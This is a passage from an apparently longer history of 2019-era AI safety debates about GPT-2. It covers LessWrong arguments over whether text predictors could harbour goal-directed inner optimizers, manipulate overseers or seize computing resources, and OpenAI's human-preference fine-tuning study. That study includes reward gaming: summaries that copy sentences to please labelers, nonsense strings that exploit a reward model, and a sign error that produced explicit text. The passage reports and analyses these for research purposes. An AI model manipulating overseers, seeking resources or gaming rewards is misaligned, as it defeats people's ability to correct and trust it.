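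In 2022, Alexander returned to Marcus's questions in *My Bet: AI Size Solves Flubs*, a post on his later blog, Astral Codex Ten. He reported that GPT-3 gave sensible answers to most of the questions GPT-2 had failed. He saw this as part of a pattern in which critics find simple mistakes and a larger model stops making them. Scene Wiki's *GPT-2*, an index to the blog, also lists a follow-up called *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*.

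The new answers are evidence against any claim that a text predictor could never handle such questions, but weaker evidence against Marcus's view that these systems lack a dependable understanding of the world. His questions had been on the internet since January 2020, so they could have been in a later model's training data. New versions with different animals and numbers would be a fairer test. By August 2020, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had also found new mistakes. In one, given a story about someone who stirs a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it, GPT-3 generated a continuation in which the drinker was dead.

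The independent writer Gwern Branwen thought GPT-3 vindicated the idea that simply enlarging neural networks makes them more general. In *Scaling hypothesis*, Branwen complained that AI researchers had no coherent account of why GPT-3 was possible and did not learn from their failed predictions. Branwen also predicted that few organisations would change their research plans because of GPT-3 and that an arms race was even less likely, but within three years large technology companies were competing to build bigger language models.

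## LessWrong threads on whether a text predictor could be dangerous or useful

Alexander had argued that prediction might be enough for general intelligence. On LessWrong, a discussion site popular in the AI safety community, people asked what such an intelligence would do. The standard fear was of a utility maximizer, an AI that picks whatever actions best serve its goal. GPT-2 only predicted words, so some commenters hoped that a much stronger version could help with alignment research without having aims of its own.

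### Replacing safety researchers with a language model

In February 2019, a user called Gurkenglas suggested in a short post, *Implications of GPT-2*, that a future GPT-2 write one side of a Turing test transcript while a human judge wrote the other. If the judge couldn't tell it was a machine, Gurkenglas wrote, people could immediately use the model to build an HCH of AI safety researchers and set it to work on alignment.

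HCH is Paul Christiano's scheme of a human who consults copies of the same human. The name is recursive, like the scheme, and stands for "humans consulting HCH". For example, a researcher asked whether a plan for controlling an AI system would work could ask one copy of herself to list the ways it might fail, another to check the mathematics, and a third to look for similar plans that had failed. Each copy could split up its own question in the same way. If everyone asks ten smaller questions and this continues for three levels, 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 copies work on the original problem, counting the researcher herself.

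Nobody can copy a researcher, so Christiano designed iterated amplification to approximate HCH by training AI assistants in stages. As a shortcut, Gurkenglas proposed having the language model play every copy. The prompt would be the start of a conversation with a safety researcher, ending in the question, and the model would write the researcher's reply. Each smaller question would start a new transcript. Generating text takes much less computing power than training a model, so anyone with enough to train one could probably run many copies.

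The idea is appealing because the answers would come from something like a large team of people with familiar motives. Gurkenglas described it as a source of superintelligence that "doesn't automatically run into utility maximizers".

But passing the Turing test is weak evidence that a model could do the job. It shows that the model can talk like a safety researcher, and GPT-2 had just shown that a model can write fluent text without careful thought. Small errors also add up in a scheme like HCH. If each of the 1,111 copies independently had a 99% chance of answering correctly, the chance that all of them did so would be about 1 in 70,000. The copies could check each other's work, but this helps only if the model is good at noticing mistakes.

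One commenter did not see how GPT-2 was a step toward passing strong versions of the Turing test. The reply was that transcripts of Turing tests, or stories about them, are the sort of thing found on the internet, so a good language model should be able to continue one. A model can predict a speaker's next words better if it can infer how intelligent the speaker is. A strong model continuing an intelligent person's speech will produce something intelligent, rather than the buzzwords and false profundity a weak model would produce.

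Another commenter objected that many real transcripts of Turing tests are bad examples to learn from because they contain the words of simple chatbots, and said that ordinary conversations between people would be better. The discussion then turned to what the prompt should say. One suggestion was to introduce the text as the transcript of a test that the machine had passed, and another was to introduce it as a conversation between two people. Someone also proposed developing a theory of which prompts are useful and safe, which was sensible because the wording of the prompt determines whom the model imitates.

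### Sorting a list and finding a median

A text predictor would need to reason to stand in for a researcher, but one commenter doubted that GPT-2 could do even simple logic unless its training data contained almost the same problem. He was "pretty sure" that it would fail to complete "if we sort the list [3,1,2,2] we get [1,".

Someone replied that GPT-2's scores on question answering suggested some modest logical ability. Given the sceptic's exact prompt, the small public version wrote properly punctuated lists that were "somewhat more sorted than not". The sceptic answered that the punctuation proved little because the web is full of lists in brackets. He then noticed that his own test was flawed, since "2,3" is probably more common online than "3,2" and a model could therefore put small numbers in order just by copying common pairs.

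He replaced it with a harder question, "The median number in the list [9,2,1,6,8] is". The median is the middle number of the sorted list, here 6, and common pairs of numbers don't help to find it. He predicted that GPT-2 would get at least one in five such questions wrong if the numbers were random. Picking one of the five numbers at random would be wrong four times in five, so GPT-2 could do much better than chance and still fit his prediction.

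The reply was about how GPT-2 picks each token at random, according to the network's probabilities. If the network gives 6 a probability of 60%, the program will write something else 40% of the time. The reply suggested raising any probability above 50% to 100%, so that the program always writes that token. But this would spoil other kinds of text. After four items in a list, for example, another comma is more likely than not, so the program would keep adding items and never finish the list.

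This would remove errors caused by the random draw, but it can't help when the network's most probable answer is wrong. If GPT-2 gave the wrong answer, 8, a probability of 60%, it would be wrong every time with this change. Nobody in the thread reported testing the prediction by trying the median question.

A later comment cited two pieces of evidence against the sceptic. A DeepMind paper by Saxton and colleagues (2019) had found that transformers trained on mathematical questions in ordinary language did well above chance, and GPT-3 could do some arithmetic without being trained specifically for it. The sceptic had asked about a model trained only to predict text from the internet, so the DeepMind result doesn't address his point. GPT-3 is much closer to what he had in mind.

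The commenter who cited GPT-3 also accused the sceptic of moving the goalposts by excluding problems that were "the exact same problem but with different labels". The sceptic explained that he meant changes of name, such as replacing X with Y in "X+1=2 therefore X=", and that he counted a sum with different numbers as a new problem. He was probably right about GPT-2. When Gary Marcus later tested it with a problem about frogs on a log, it answered seventeen instead of seven. But Gurkenglas had written about a future version, and GPT-3's arithmetic makes the sceptic's objection to that claim much weaker.

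### Whether GPT-2 was a utility maximizer

One commenter challenged the claim that a language model is safer than a utility maximizer. GPT-2's training minimizes a loss function, which measures how badly it predicts the next word, so the commenter asked whether GPT-2 was also maximizing something.

The difference is easier to see in symbols. A utility maximizer looks at each available action a and picks the one with the highest expected utility:

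chosen action = the a that maximizes E[U | a]

Here U is how good the outcome is by the agent's measure, and E means the average over what might happen. To make this choice, the agent has to predict the effects of its actions on the world. Training a language model instead changes the parameters θ by a small step:

new θ = old θ − η × (slope of the loss at old θ)

The slope shows how the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly, and η is a small number that sets the step size. This method is called gradient descent. The loss depends only on the probability the model gave to the word that came next in the training text, not on what readers do after seeing the model's output.

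The defender of Gurkenglas's proposal made roughly this distinction, but also claimed that training a network involves no model of the world. The sceptic pointed out that the weights might contain one implicitly, and the defender rightly conceded the point. Alexander's argument depended on the same idea, that a program learns about the world because this helps it predict text. The safety case therefore has to rest on how the model uses what it has learned, rather than on its ignorance.

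The sceptic then described a more unusual danger. Suppose training produced a system whose goal was a perfect score on its current prediction, and the system became superintelligent. It might write something that led people to run it many more times on very easy text, in situations it could not distinguish from the present one. If it expected a million easy runs and only one hard run, it could conclude that it was almost certainly in an easy run already. It would then have a reason to influence people even though it cared only about its current prediction.

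The reply was that the sceptic was "imagining ghosts in the machine". During training, the model's predictions do not affect which text it sees next, so a strategy for getting easier text would bring no benefit. Effort put into such a strategy would make its predictions worse, so training would discourage it. The chat with a judge begins only after training, when there is no correct next word and so no loss to minimize.

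The sceptic suggested how such a goal might arise anyway. A big enough network could score perfectly on its training text by memorizing it, but would then be useless on new text. Developers therefore often add a penalty for large weights, which favours simpler solutions, and "minimize the loss on the current prediction" might be a simple goal for a network to end up with. He did not explain why a network with that goal would predict better than one with no goal. He later decided that his description was confusing and that the problem was inner optimizers, the goal-directed processes that might arise inside a trained model.

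Both sides allowed for the same exception. The defender had also written that training would produce nothing but a predictor "barring inner optimizers". Four months later, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) used the term "mesa-optimization" for the case where a learned model, such as a neural network, is itself an optimizer. The defender was right that ordinary training doesn't reward a model for influencing its future inputs, but this doesn't rule out a goal that arises as a by-product of learning to predict.

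### Asking the model to solve alignment

A second LessWrong thread, on a post about two small experiments with the smallest GPT-2, was more about whether language models were worth building. One commenter didn't understand how OpenAI's research would prevent an AI disaster, since it seemed more likely to bring one sooner. Others replied that people in the community also disagreed about OpenAI, and that if it worked only on safety, many of its researchers would leave to continue their current work somewhere less careful.

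Another commenter suggested that a language model could be useful for safety even if its developers had not built it for that. A researcher could prompt a superhuman model with "A brilliant solution to the AI alignment problem is...", read its answer, then add "The biggest risk with the above scheme is..." and let it continue.

Someone replied that a stronger GPT-2 would write what an average internet user would think of as a brilliant solution. Training rewards likely text, whether or not it is correct. The reply added that making the idea more useful leads back to Christiano's research, which tries to train a system to imitate an organisation of humans. That organisation, known as HCH, is one way to give the model a better author to imitate.

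The first commenter suggested attributing the prompt to a different author, someone who had won both a Turing Award and a Fields Medal, top awards in computing and mathematics, and had just had an incredible insight about alignment. A mediocre idea would then be an unlikely continuation. Alternatively, the prompt could describe several famous computer science problems, each followed by its brilliant solution, and end with the alignment problem.

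The claim about prizes is a weak fix because no one had won both. A text that begins this way is probably fiction or the work of a crank, and a good predictor would continue it accordingly. The list of solved problems is better because it shows the model what a good answer looks like without making an implausible claim. OpenAI later used worked examples in GPT-3's prompts for the same reason. But a prompt can only bring out abilities the model already has. If no human has solved alignment, the model would have to work out a solution itself, because the training data contains none to copy.

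The commenter also argued that GPT-2 was at worst harmless, because it could help with alignment if anyone could improve it radically, and would not matter for AGI if nobody could. The first half is too hopeful, since a much better model might speed up the development of dangerous systems more than it helped with safety. As for the second half, being irrelevant to AGI would not rule out the fake news and spam that OpenAI was worried about.

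### Executing behaviour or pursuing goals

One person joked that it would be ironic if the model turned the whole world into computing hardware to solve alignment. Someone replied by asking which part of a language model's code would do that. They used a distinction from Scott Alexander and called a language model a "behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer". A vending machine is a simple behavior-executor. It drops a can when someone presses a button, and if the can gets stuck, it does not try another way to deliver the drink.

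The objection was that a program able to answer complicated technical questions is nothing like a vending machine. It would probably have to be a "consequentialist", meaning that it chooses outputs for their results, and have a model of itself and its surroundings. Such a system would infer that more computers would help it give better answers.

Defenders of the language model had three main examples on their side:

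| System | What it does well | What it chooses between |
|---|---|---|
| A calculator | Multiplies very large numbers | Digits |
| Deep Blue, the chess computer | Looks ahead many moves | Moves on a chessboard |
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | Plans better than any human player | Places to put a stone |

AlphaGo plans only moves on a board, so its plans never include bribing its opponent. A language model similarly chooses only the next word. One defender of language models accepted that such a system might have a detailed model of the world, and even of itself, but argued that this would be harmless unless the system used that model to choose outputs for their effects. For the same reason, he thought people could build a superintelligent language model without solving the problems of embedded agency, which arise when an agent must reason about a world that contains it.

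The examples support part of his case, since they show that great skill in one area does not require wider ambitions. But the objector pointed out that Go does not require any knowledge of people or computers, while answering every kind of technical question might. The defender replied that knowledge and goals can be separate. This seems logically right, but it does not settle whether they would stay separate in a very capable system. The defender admitted that he was a novice speculating about things he did not understand well.

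One commenter in the thread worried that the danger could come from the training process, since a powerful training algorithm might seek resources to build a more accurate model. Another participant replied that gradient descent is simple enough to teach in a second-year calculus course, and that it searches among possible models, whereas seizing resources requires a search among plans. The first commenter answered that researchers were already developing more complicated methods, including programs that design neural networks, and that these might come to plan ahead. That remains a reasonable worry about other kinds of training, but it had little to do with how OpenAI trained GPT-2.

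### Predicting people who have goals

The best argument for caution came from someone who otherwise defended language models. Much of the text on the internet comes from people pursuing goals, so a program may have to do some of the same thinking to predict it well. Predicting the next move in a record of grandmaster chess, for instance, requires the ability to find good moves. Predicting a general's orders might similarly require the ability to plan a campaign.

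The commenter quoted an earlier post, which said that predicting such reasoners can become a search over a set of programs "that contains consequentialist reasoners". Such a search might find a program that predicts people well because it is itself a goal-directed reasoner. People on the forum called these hidden reasoners "daemons", an older name for inner optimizers. This was the risk the commenter would worry about most in a superhuman language model.

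The thread partly separated two dangers. The model could contain a planner that has its own goals and chooses its predictions to serve them. Or the model could have no goals but write a harmful plan because the prompt calls for one, and a person could then carry it out. One participant thought most of the danger lay in working out such a plan, since carrying it out would be only a small further step. Another replied that humanity had known for decades how to cause a nuclear winter and had not done it. Still, he accepted that a powerful model with no goals could produce information that was dangerous in itself.

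The nuclear comparison is only partly reassuring, because few people control nuclear weapons and they have strong reasons not to use them, whereas a useful language model might have millions of users. The argument about hidden reasoners is more speculative. A goal-directed process could be useful for prediction, but a model can also represent a general's goals as a novelist does, without adopting them. Nobody in 2019 could inspect a large network well enough to tell whether it was pursuing goals or only representing them.

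### Steven Byrnes on training data and easy predictions

Steven Byrnes, who then worked on AI safety alongside a full-time job, made the fullest case for the hopeful view that summer in *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety*. Self-supervised learning means hiding part of some data and training a system to predict the hidden part from the rest. GPT-2 was trained this way, and Byrnes thought the human brain mostly learns this way too. He took seriously the possibility that developers would reach AGI by this method alone.

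Byrnes saw several advantages over reinforcement learning. Developers would not have to write a reward for good answers, which a system might learn to exploit. A system trained on human writing would also learn what people normally mean. If asked how humans might cure Alzheimer's disease, it should describe the kind of cure people want, whereas a machine with an alien way of thinking might exploit a loophole in the definition of "cure".

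He proposed four restrictions to keep such a system safe:

- It would only answer questions and take no other actions.
- People would ask about imaginary situations that the answer could not affect, such as how someone might design a better solar cell in a world without AGI.
- Developers would fix the training data and its order in advance, and stop the system from learning once training ended.
- People would get answers through its normal task of filling in hidden data, instead of building a new interface.

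Byrnes expected readers to object that the system would threaten or manipulate people to get files full of zeros, which are easy to predict. He answered that after a bad prediction, gradient descent changes the model so that it would have been more likely to get that piece of data right. If the model happened to find a strategy for getting easier files, later training would be just as likely to remove it. Gurkenglas's defender had given the same reply, but Byrnes made explicit the important condition that the data is fixed.

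A commenter raised the problem of the average internet user again, arguing that a model trained on medical textbooks and asked for a cure for Alzheimer's would repeat what humans have said about curing it. Byrnes replied that a journal article might describe a treated cell but leave out what the scientists saw under the microscope. Understanding biology, possibly better than any human does, could help a model fill in that gap, and people could then ask it about an experiment nobody had run. He also suggested adding a special marker to the 50 clearest and most insightful articles ever written, then using the marker in prompts. The commenter answered that the system would still predict the most likely text, so it would learn to be unreliable wherever human writing was unreliable.

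Byrnes made the better case about what a predictor could know, while the commenter made the better case about what it would write by default. The commenter also pointed out that finding a new cure would probably require searching through many solutions, and that a search can find answers no human would have considered. This weakens the claim that a text predictor would naturally suggest only normal cures that humans would find acceptable.

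### Manipulation through outputs

On 20 August, Byrnes qualified his earlier argument in *Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions*. He considered what happens when a system's answers affect the data it receives, which he called an interactive environment. Developers might create one deliberately, for example by asking a system to name a promising material for solar cells and then giving it journal articles about that material so that it could answer further questions.

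Suppose the system looks for the likeliest combination of an answer and the text that follows. With invented numbers, its choice might look like this:

| Answer | Probability of the answer | Probability of the likeliest article to follow | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyrite | 0.6 | 0.001 | 0.0006 |
| Another material | 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.004 |

The system rates pyrite as the better answer, but it names the other material because the articles about it are easier to predict. This answer is manipulative in Byrnes's sense because the system selected it partly for its effect on what comes next.

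A user called interstice replied that a model can avoid this problem by drawing the answer according to its own probability and ignoring the text that follows. It would then name pyrite 60% of the time. Even if there are a thousand possible articles about pyrite, each with a small probability, their probabilities must add up to 100%. This reply fits GPT-2 well, because GPT-2 generates text one token at a time from what came before. Byrnes accepted the argument for systems with consistent probabilities, but was thinking about future systems that might search by rules of thumb and make human-like mistakes about probability.

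An interactive environment could also arise by accident. In Byrnes's example, developers watch a system's predictions during training, and the system comes to believe that they will react to its predictions. It writes "Help I'm trapped in a GPU!" and claims that it will suffer unless they give it zeros. If they comply, its next data is very easy to predict.

interstice argued that gradient descent would discourage this. If a system predicts a law about potatoes and the real text mentions corn, training makes "corn" more likely. A cry for help would almost always be a wrong prediction of the next word, so training would make it less likely, however easy the later data became. Byrnes agreed that he had made the same argument a few weeks earlier. He now thought that manipulation could arise as a side effect of something training does reward.

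He first explained that a good text predictor needs to recognise context. Someone who predicts the next image on television by noticing that a commercial break is starting has also implicitly predicted the next few minutes. A text predictor might rate statement X as likely and event Y as unlikely, then infer that writing X would cause Y. It should then raise its estimate of Y. If it mistakenly lowers its estimate of X instead, a consequence of its answer has influenced the answer.

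Byrnes expected a good system to get this right more often than not, but saw no way to guarantee it. Another commenter still doubted that training would encourage strategic behaviour, since a system that only predicts the next token from earlier text gains no information by looking ahead. On the evidence in the exchange, interstice had the stronger argument about systems like GPT-2. Byrnes showed that a mistake could produce a manipulative answer, but did not explain why many such mistakes would add up to a consistent plan. He added a note to his earlier post saying he had become less confident in it, and later wrote that he was no longer personally excited about the whole approach.

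### Predictions that make themselves true

A prediction can affect the world without any threat or trick. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trusted system publishes the probability that a bank will fail. If it publishes 10%, customers stay fairly calm and the bank has a 10% chance of failing. If it publishes 99%, they rush to withdraw their money and the bank has a 99% chance of failing. Both predictions are accurate because each helps bring about the situation it describes.

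However, the loss, calculated as for a language model, averages about 0.33 for the calm prediction and 0.06 for the alarming one, because a nearly certain event is easier to predict. A system that compared the two results would therefore publish the alarming prediction and ruin the bank, even if it had no dislike of banks.

Abram Demski, a MIRI researcher who had co-written the posts on embedded agency, turned this problem into a story in October 2019. In *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, an intern at a start-up worries about the company's new prediction machine. If everyone uses it, stocks will rise when it predicts a rise and fall when it predicts a fall. Several answers could then be correct, and something has to determine which one the machine gives. Demski also connected the problem to inner optimizers. If a part of the machine gains influence when its predictions are right, it can gain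 more by making them come true.

interstice had already given a partial answer in the discussion of Byrnes's post. As a system learns from the results of its own predictions, it should settle on one that confirms itself, which mathematicians call a fixed point. But gradient descent makes small local changes and does not compare all the fixed points to find the one with the lowest loss. In the bank example, it would probably settle on whichever prediction was closer to where it started. This removes the incentive to prefer disaster, though the system could still reach the bad prediction by accident.

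Avoiding self-fulfilling predictions entirely would also have a drawback. One commenter pointed out that the prediction "You aren't going to think about ice cream" makes itself false, and that a useful system should give predictions that remain true after people hear them. Byrnes preferred a system that did not reason about the effects of its answers. He meant his questions about a world without AGI to prevent such reasoning, since an answer cannot change an imaginary world.

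### From predictors to agents

The debate resumed in September 2022, when janus published *Simulators*, a widely read forum post that linked to *Implications of GPT-2*. *Simulators* argued that a model such as GPT-3 is best understood as a simulator that can produce many characters, which may have goals even if the model does not. On this view, Gurkenglas's imitation researcher is one such character, and the worry about predicting goal-directed people becomes a question about which characters a prompt produces.

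Critics replied that predicting a person is a different and harder task than being one, so a network that predicts people well need not think like them. People also disagreed about how much GPT-2 had proved. Some thought it showed that a large collection of learned rules of thumb could do human mental work without any hidden planning. Others thought the main reason it didn't seek power was that it was not very good at thinking.

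Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train language models to complete long tasks with software tools. The model still produces text, but other programs can run that text as commands, and the results become part of what the model reads next. Developers now deliberately create the kind of interactive environment Byrnes described. The training also rewards the model when a series of outputs leads to a successful result, so later consequences affect which behaviour it learns. The best replies of 2019 depended on fixed data and on a loss that covered only the next word. They still apply to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, but they give little reassurance about a model later trained as an agent.

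## OpenAI's alignment experiment: training GPT-2 on human preferences

In September 2019, OpenAI published the main alignment experiment on GPT-2 from this period, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019). The researchers hired people to compare passages GPT-2 had written, then used those comparisons to train the model to write what people preferred. Developers later used this method, now called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to build chatbots such as ChatGPT. The researchers reported mixed results. The model quickly learned to write cheerful fiction, but when they trained it to summarize articles, it mostly learned to copy from them.

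### Why safety researchers wanted language models

OpenAI had already tried the method on simpler problems. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues showed people short clips of agents playing simple video games, asked which clips looked better, and trained the agents on the answers. This let them teach a goal without writing a formula for it, but video games involve very little of what people care about. *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) explained that OpenAI wanted to bring such techniques closer to ordinary conversation between people and machines, which it considered key to learning about human values.

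Iterated amplification and debate, OpenAI's plans for supervising more capable systems, also depended on language. Five days after the GPT-2 announcement, Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell of OpenAI published *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), which gives an example of two systems debating before a human judge about where someone should go on holiday. One recommends Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge may not have thought of either point but can follow both. Irving and Askell hoped the most convincing case would usually be the true one, because a capable opponent could expose a lie.

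Irving and Askell wrote in 2019 that debates in natural language were "well beyond the capabilities of present AI systems", so they proposed studying the human side first, with people debating in place of machines. In one informal trial, two people argued about whether a picture showed a cat or a dog before a judge who couldn't see it. Each could reveal one pixel at the end, and the honest debater usually won. In another trial, on theoretical computer science, the judge believed the dishonest debater. The judge had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater didn't notice.

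Debate can only work if people are good enough judges, and whether they are is a question about psychology. In the blog post announcing their paper *AI safety needs social scientists*, Irving and Askell said OpenAI was starting this research and hiring social scientists to do it.

Irving, Christiano and six colleagues used GPT-2 to work on the machine side of the problem. They thought language models were probably not ready for debate or amplification in general, so they began with simpler tasks in which a person only had to choose the best piece of text.

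### Turning choices into a reward

Ziegler and colleagues used the 774M version of GPT-2, which OpenAI had made public the month before. For each opening, the model wrote four continuations, and a worker hired through Scale AI, a company that supplies labelled data, picked the best. Because reading the opening took time, offering four options instead of two got more information from each worker.

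An earlier version of the experiment asked workers, known as labelers, to rate each text from 1 to 10. Careful labelers often used the scale differently from one another, and their standards drifted as the model's writing changed. Asking labelers to choose the best of four texts avoided both problems.

The researchers next trained a reward model, a network that predicts which outputs people will prefer. They started with a copy of GPT-2 and replaced its last layer with one that produces a single number, r, for each continuation. If the labeler picked option b, the loss for that comparison is:

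loss = −ln [ e^(r_b) / (e^(r₀) + e^(r₁) + e^(r₂) + e^(r₃)) ]

The fraction converts the four scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Training reduces the average loss, which raises the probability of the options people chose. This is the same kind of loss that OpenAI used to train GPT-2, with four continuations in place of thousands of possible next tokens. (The formula in the paper lacks the minus sign, but a loss that training is supposed to reduce needs one.)

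Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reward model scores four continuations like this:

| Option | Score | Probability that a labeler picks it | Loss if the labeler does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| B | 1 | 0.22 | 1.49 |
| C | 0 | 0.08 | 2.49 |
| D | 0 | 0.08 | 2.49 |

If the labeler picks C, the loss is large, and training will raise C's score relative to the others.

The reward model can then score new text without a person reading it. In the main experiments, GPT-2 wrote two million continuations during training, while the labelers made at most 60,000 comparisons per model.

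### The penalty for drifting

The last step was reinforcement learning. GPT-2 generated a continuation, the reward model scored it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization adjusted GPT-2's parameters to make high-scoring text more likely.

A reward model is only reliable on text similar to what the labelers have seen. If GPT-2 is free to write anything, it may find strange text that scores well although no person would choose it. Ziegler and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty from the score:

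R = r − β × ln(π / ρ)

Here ρ is the probability that the original GPT-2 assigns to the continuation, and π is the probability that the version in training assigns to it. The penalty grows when the new model assigns a high probability to text that the original would almost never produce, and β sets the penalty's weight. Averaged over the new model's output, ln(π / ρ) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

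With invented scores and probabilities, an ordinary cheerful sentence and a meaningless string of cheerful words might compare as follows:

| Continuation | Score r | Original model's probability, ρ | New model's probability, π | Total R if β = 0.1 | Total R if β = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful sentence | 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| String of cheerful words | 1.5 | 0.00000002 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 1.09 |

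In this example, the reward model scores the meaningless string above the sentence. With the higher β, which Ziegler and colleagues used for news articles, the penalty removes nearly all of the string's score and the sentence scores higher overall, but with the lower β, which they used for Reddit posts, the string still scores higher. For fiction, they adjusted β during training to keep the average drift near a target.

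They also tested training without the penalty, using a program that could tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones in place of the labelers. GPT-2 soon gave nearly the same answer to every opening, a string of words that included "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The program rated this as positive with 99.97% probability. A person would have rejected it at once, but the program was trained on reviews and had not learned to mark down nonsense.

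### Cheerful and descriptive fiction

In two of the four tasks, GPT-2 continued short excerpts from novels. Labelers picked the happiest continuation in one task and the most vividly descriptive in the other. In one excerpt, three nervous people approach a constable at a police station. The original GPT-2 had them ask to speak to an officer, while the version trained to write happier continuations had the constable stand up smiling, delighted to see them.

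The researchers tested each model on 1,024 excerpts, and a majority of three labelers decided each comparison. The table shows how often they preferred a model trained on 5,000 human choices:

| Compared with | Happy continuations | Descriptive continuations |
|---|---|---|
| The original GPT-2 | 88% | 86% |
| A version trained to satisfy the Amazon review program | 77% | Not tested |
| A version trained on 20,000 choices | 48% | 47% |

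Five thousand choices is a small number, and quadrupling it made little difference. GPT-2 had probably already learned from the web what happy and descriptive writing look like, so the labelers only had to indicate which kind they wanted. The 77% result is also good evidence for the team's main idea, because the review program was a poor substitute for asking people, even though someone who wanted cheerful stories without paying for human judgements might reasonably have used it.

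The researchers acknowledged a weakness in these figures, which is that the labelers who judged the finished models came from the same pool as those whose choices were used to train them. High scores therefore show that GPT-2 learned to write text these labelers preferred, which may not have been what the researchers wanted. This mattered a great deal for summaries but hardly at all for cheerful stories.

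### Summaries that were mostly copies

The other two tasks were to summarize news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, and posts from Reddit. The main models used 60,000 choices each. The researchers also kept collecting choices as GPT-2 changed, so that the reward model would see its latest writing. The table shows how often labelers preferred the results to each alternative:

| Compared with | Reddit posts | News articles |
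|---|---|---|
| The original GPT-2 | 96% | 91% |
| GPT-2 fine-tuned on human-written summaries | 97% | 80% |
| The human-written summaries themselves | 96% | 84% |
| The first three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

The model's summaries beat human-written ones 96% of the time but lost to the first three sentences of the post, which was suspicious. Ziegler and colleagues examined its output and found that it had become a "smart copier", copying whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news.

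The fine-tuned model usually skipped useless openings when it summarized Reddit posts. Its summaries began with the post's first three words 28% of the time, but only 0.2% of the time when the post began with a greeting or a filler word such as "okay". Training on human choices may not have caused this, because the original GPT-2 also skipped such openings.

Copying had one real advantage. The researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind for statements that the source did not support:

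| Model | Accurate summaries of Reddit posts | Accurate summaries of news |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Fine-tuned on human-written summaries | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Trained on human choices | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Trained on both | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

The models that used their own words often swapped names or wrongly combined sentences. The researchers told labelers to mark down invented information but did not mention copying. GPT-2 copied occasionally before this training, and since copied sentences were usually accurate, the reward encouraged more copying. Under this explanation, the labelers followed their instructions, but the instructions were flawed.

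The labelers preferred the first three sentences of a news article to the human-written summary 89% of the time. The researchers judged the human summaries to be accurate and better at capturing the overall message. OpenAI concluded that the labelers wanted to work quickly and had adopted a simple rule, "if the summary copies, then select it". Checking whether a sentence appears in an article is much faster than judging whether a paraphrase is accurate.

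This probably explains the news results, but some of the Reddit summaries were also easy to beat because users had written them at the end of their own posts, sometimes as jokes. One long, heartfelt post about a musician ended with the summary "Emma music gud yes very love magic". A labeler could prefer three copied sentences to that without being lazy.

The choices were also noisy. Two of the researchers picked the same option out of four about 60% of the time, and a researcher and a labeler agreed only about 40% of the time. Random guessing would give 25%. On Reddit posts, the model trained on 60,000 choices lost to the one trained on 30,000. Ziegler and colleagues thought this was probably noise, but they had trained too few models to measure how much the results varied by chance.

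The result is a practical example of a problem Stuart Armstrong had raised in the value learning series, that different combinations of preferences and ways of choosing can produce the same behaviour. A labeler who picks a copied summary may like it best or may just want to finish the job quickly. The reward model is trained only on the choice, so it treats both cases alike. Irving and Askell had asked whether people are good enough judges for debate, and the same question turned out to matter for summarization, a much easier task.

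Ziegler and colleagues blamed the quality of the data, especially their decision to collect it continuously. Scale AI usually had about half an hour to return each answer. By the time it identified a careless worker, some of that person's choices had already been used to train the reward model. The researchers recommended collecting choices in large batches, with time to check each batch before training continued. They also suggested asking labelers to describe what was wrong with a summary, because people might agree on that more often than on which of four flawed summaries was best.

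For the follow-up, *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020), OpenAI hired a few contractors, communicated with them much more closely, and paid them a flat hourly rate, which gave them less reason to rush.

### The sign error

While reorganising the code, the team introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward in one training run, so the model learned to write what the labelers liked least.

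A reversed reward would normally produce gibberish, because reversing the whole formula also turns the drift penalty into a bonus for drifting. But the same bug reversed the sign of the penalty too. The two reversals presumably cancelled out, leaving the model to maximize:

R = −r − β × ln(π / ρ)

GPT-2 continued to write natural English but was optimizing for the lowest possible score. The task was to write happy continuations, and the instructions told labelers to rate sexually explicit text as strongly negative. GPT-2 therefore soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the opening was innocent.

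The researchers were asleep and found out only after training had finished. They suggested something like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any assembly-line worker stop production. A labeler who kept seeing obscene continuations could then have stopped the training run.

The forum user Writer later posted *The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd*, the script of a video about the incident. In the script, one researcher makes a typo and creates an "evil AI". But Ziegler and colleagues attributed the bug to a code change and did not blame anyone in particular. The model was also only maximizing the reward the researchers had accidentally given it.

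The more serious lesson is that little separated success from what the researchers called "maximally bad output". To learn what people want, a reward model also has to learn what they hate, and the same training method can be used to optimize for either. A better reward model would have made the reversed result worse. The harm in this case was some offensive fiction seen by a few paid readers, but nobody could have stopped the run while it was happening.

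### How alignment researchers received the paper

The Alignment Newsletter had listed GPT and BERT by title only, but it summarized this experiment in full under the heading "Learning human intent". The heading fit because the method came from existing alignment research and only the use of a large language model was new.

Interest beyond that seems to have been modest. One LessWrong commenter who wrote at length about the 2020 follow-up said they had not read the original closely when it came out. The same commenter thought OpenAI had combined two almost unrelated ideas, collecting people's preferences between texts and using reinforcement learning to maximize a score for whole passages. The distinction is useful because a developer could collect the same preferences and train on them another way. Gwern Branwen used the method to train GPT-2 on music, as he described in *GPT-2 preference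 learning*.

### Whether safety research led to larger models

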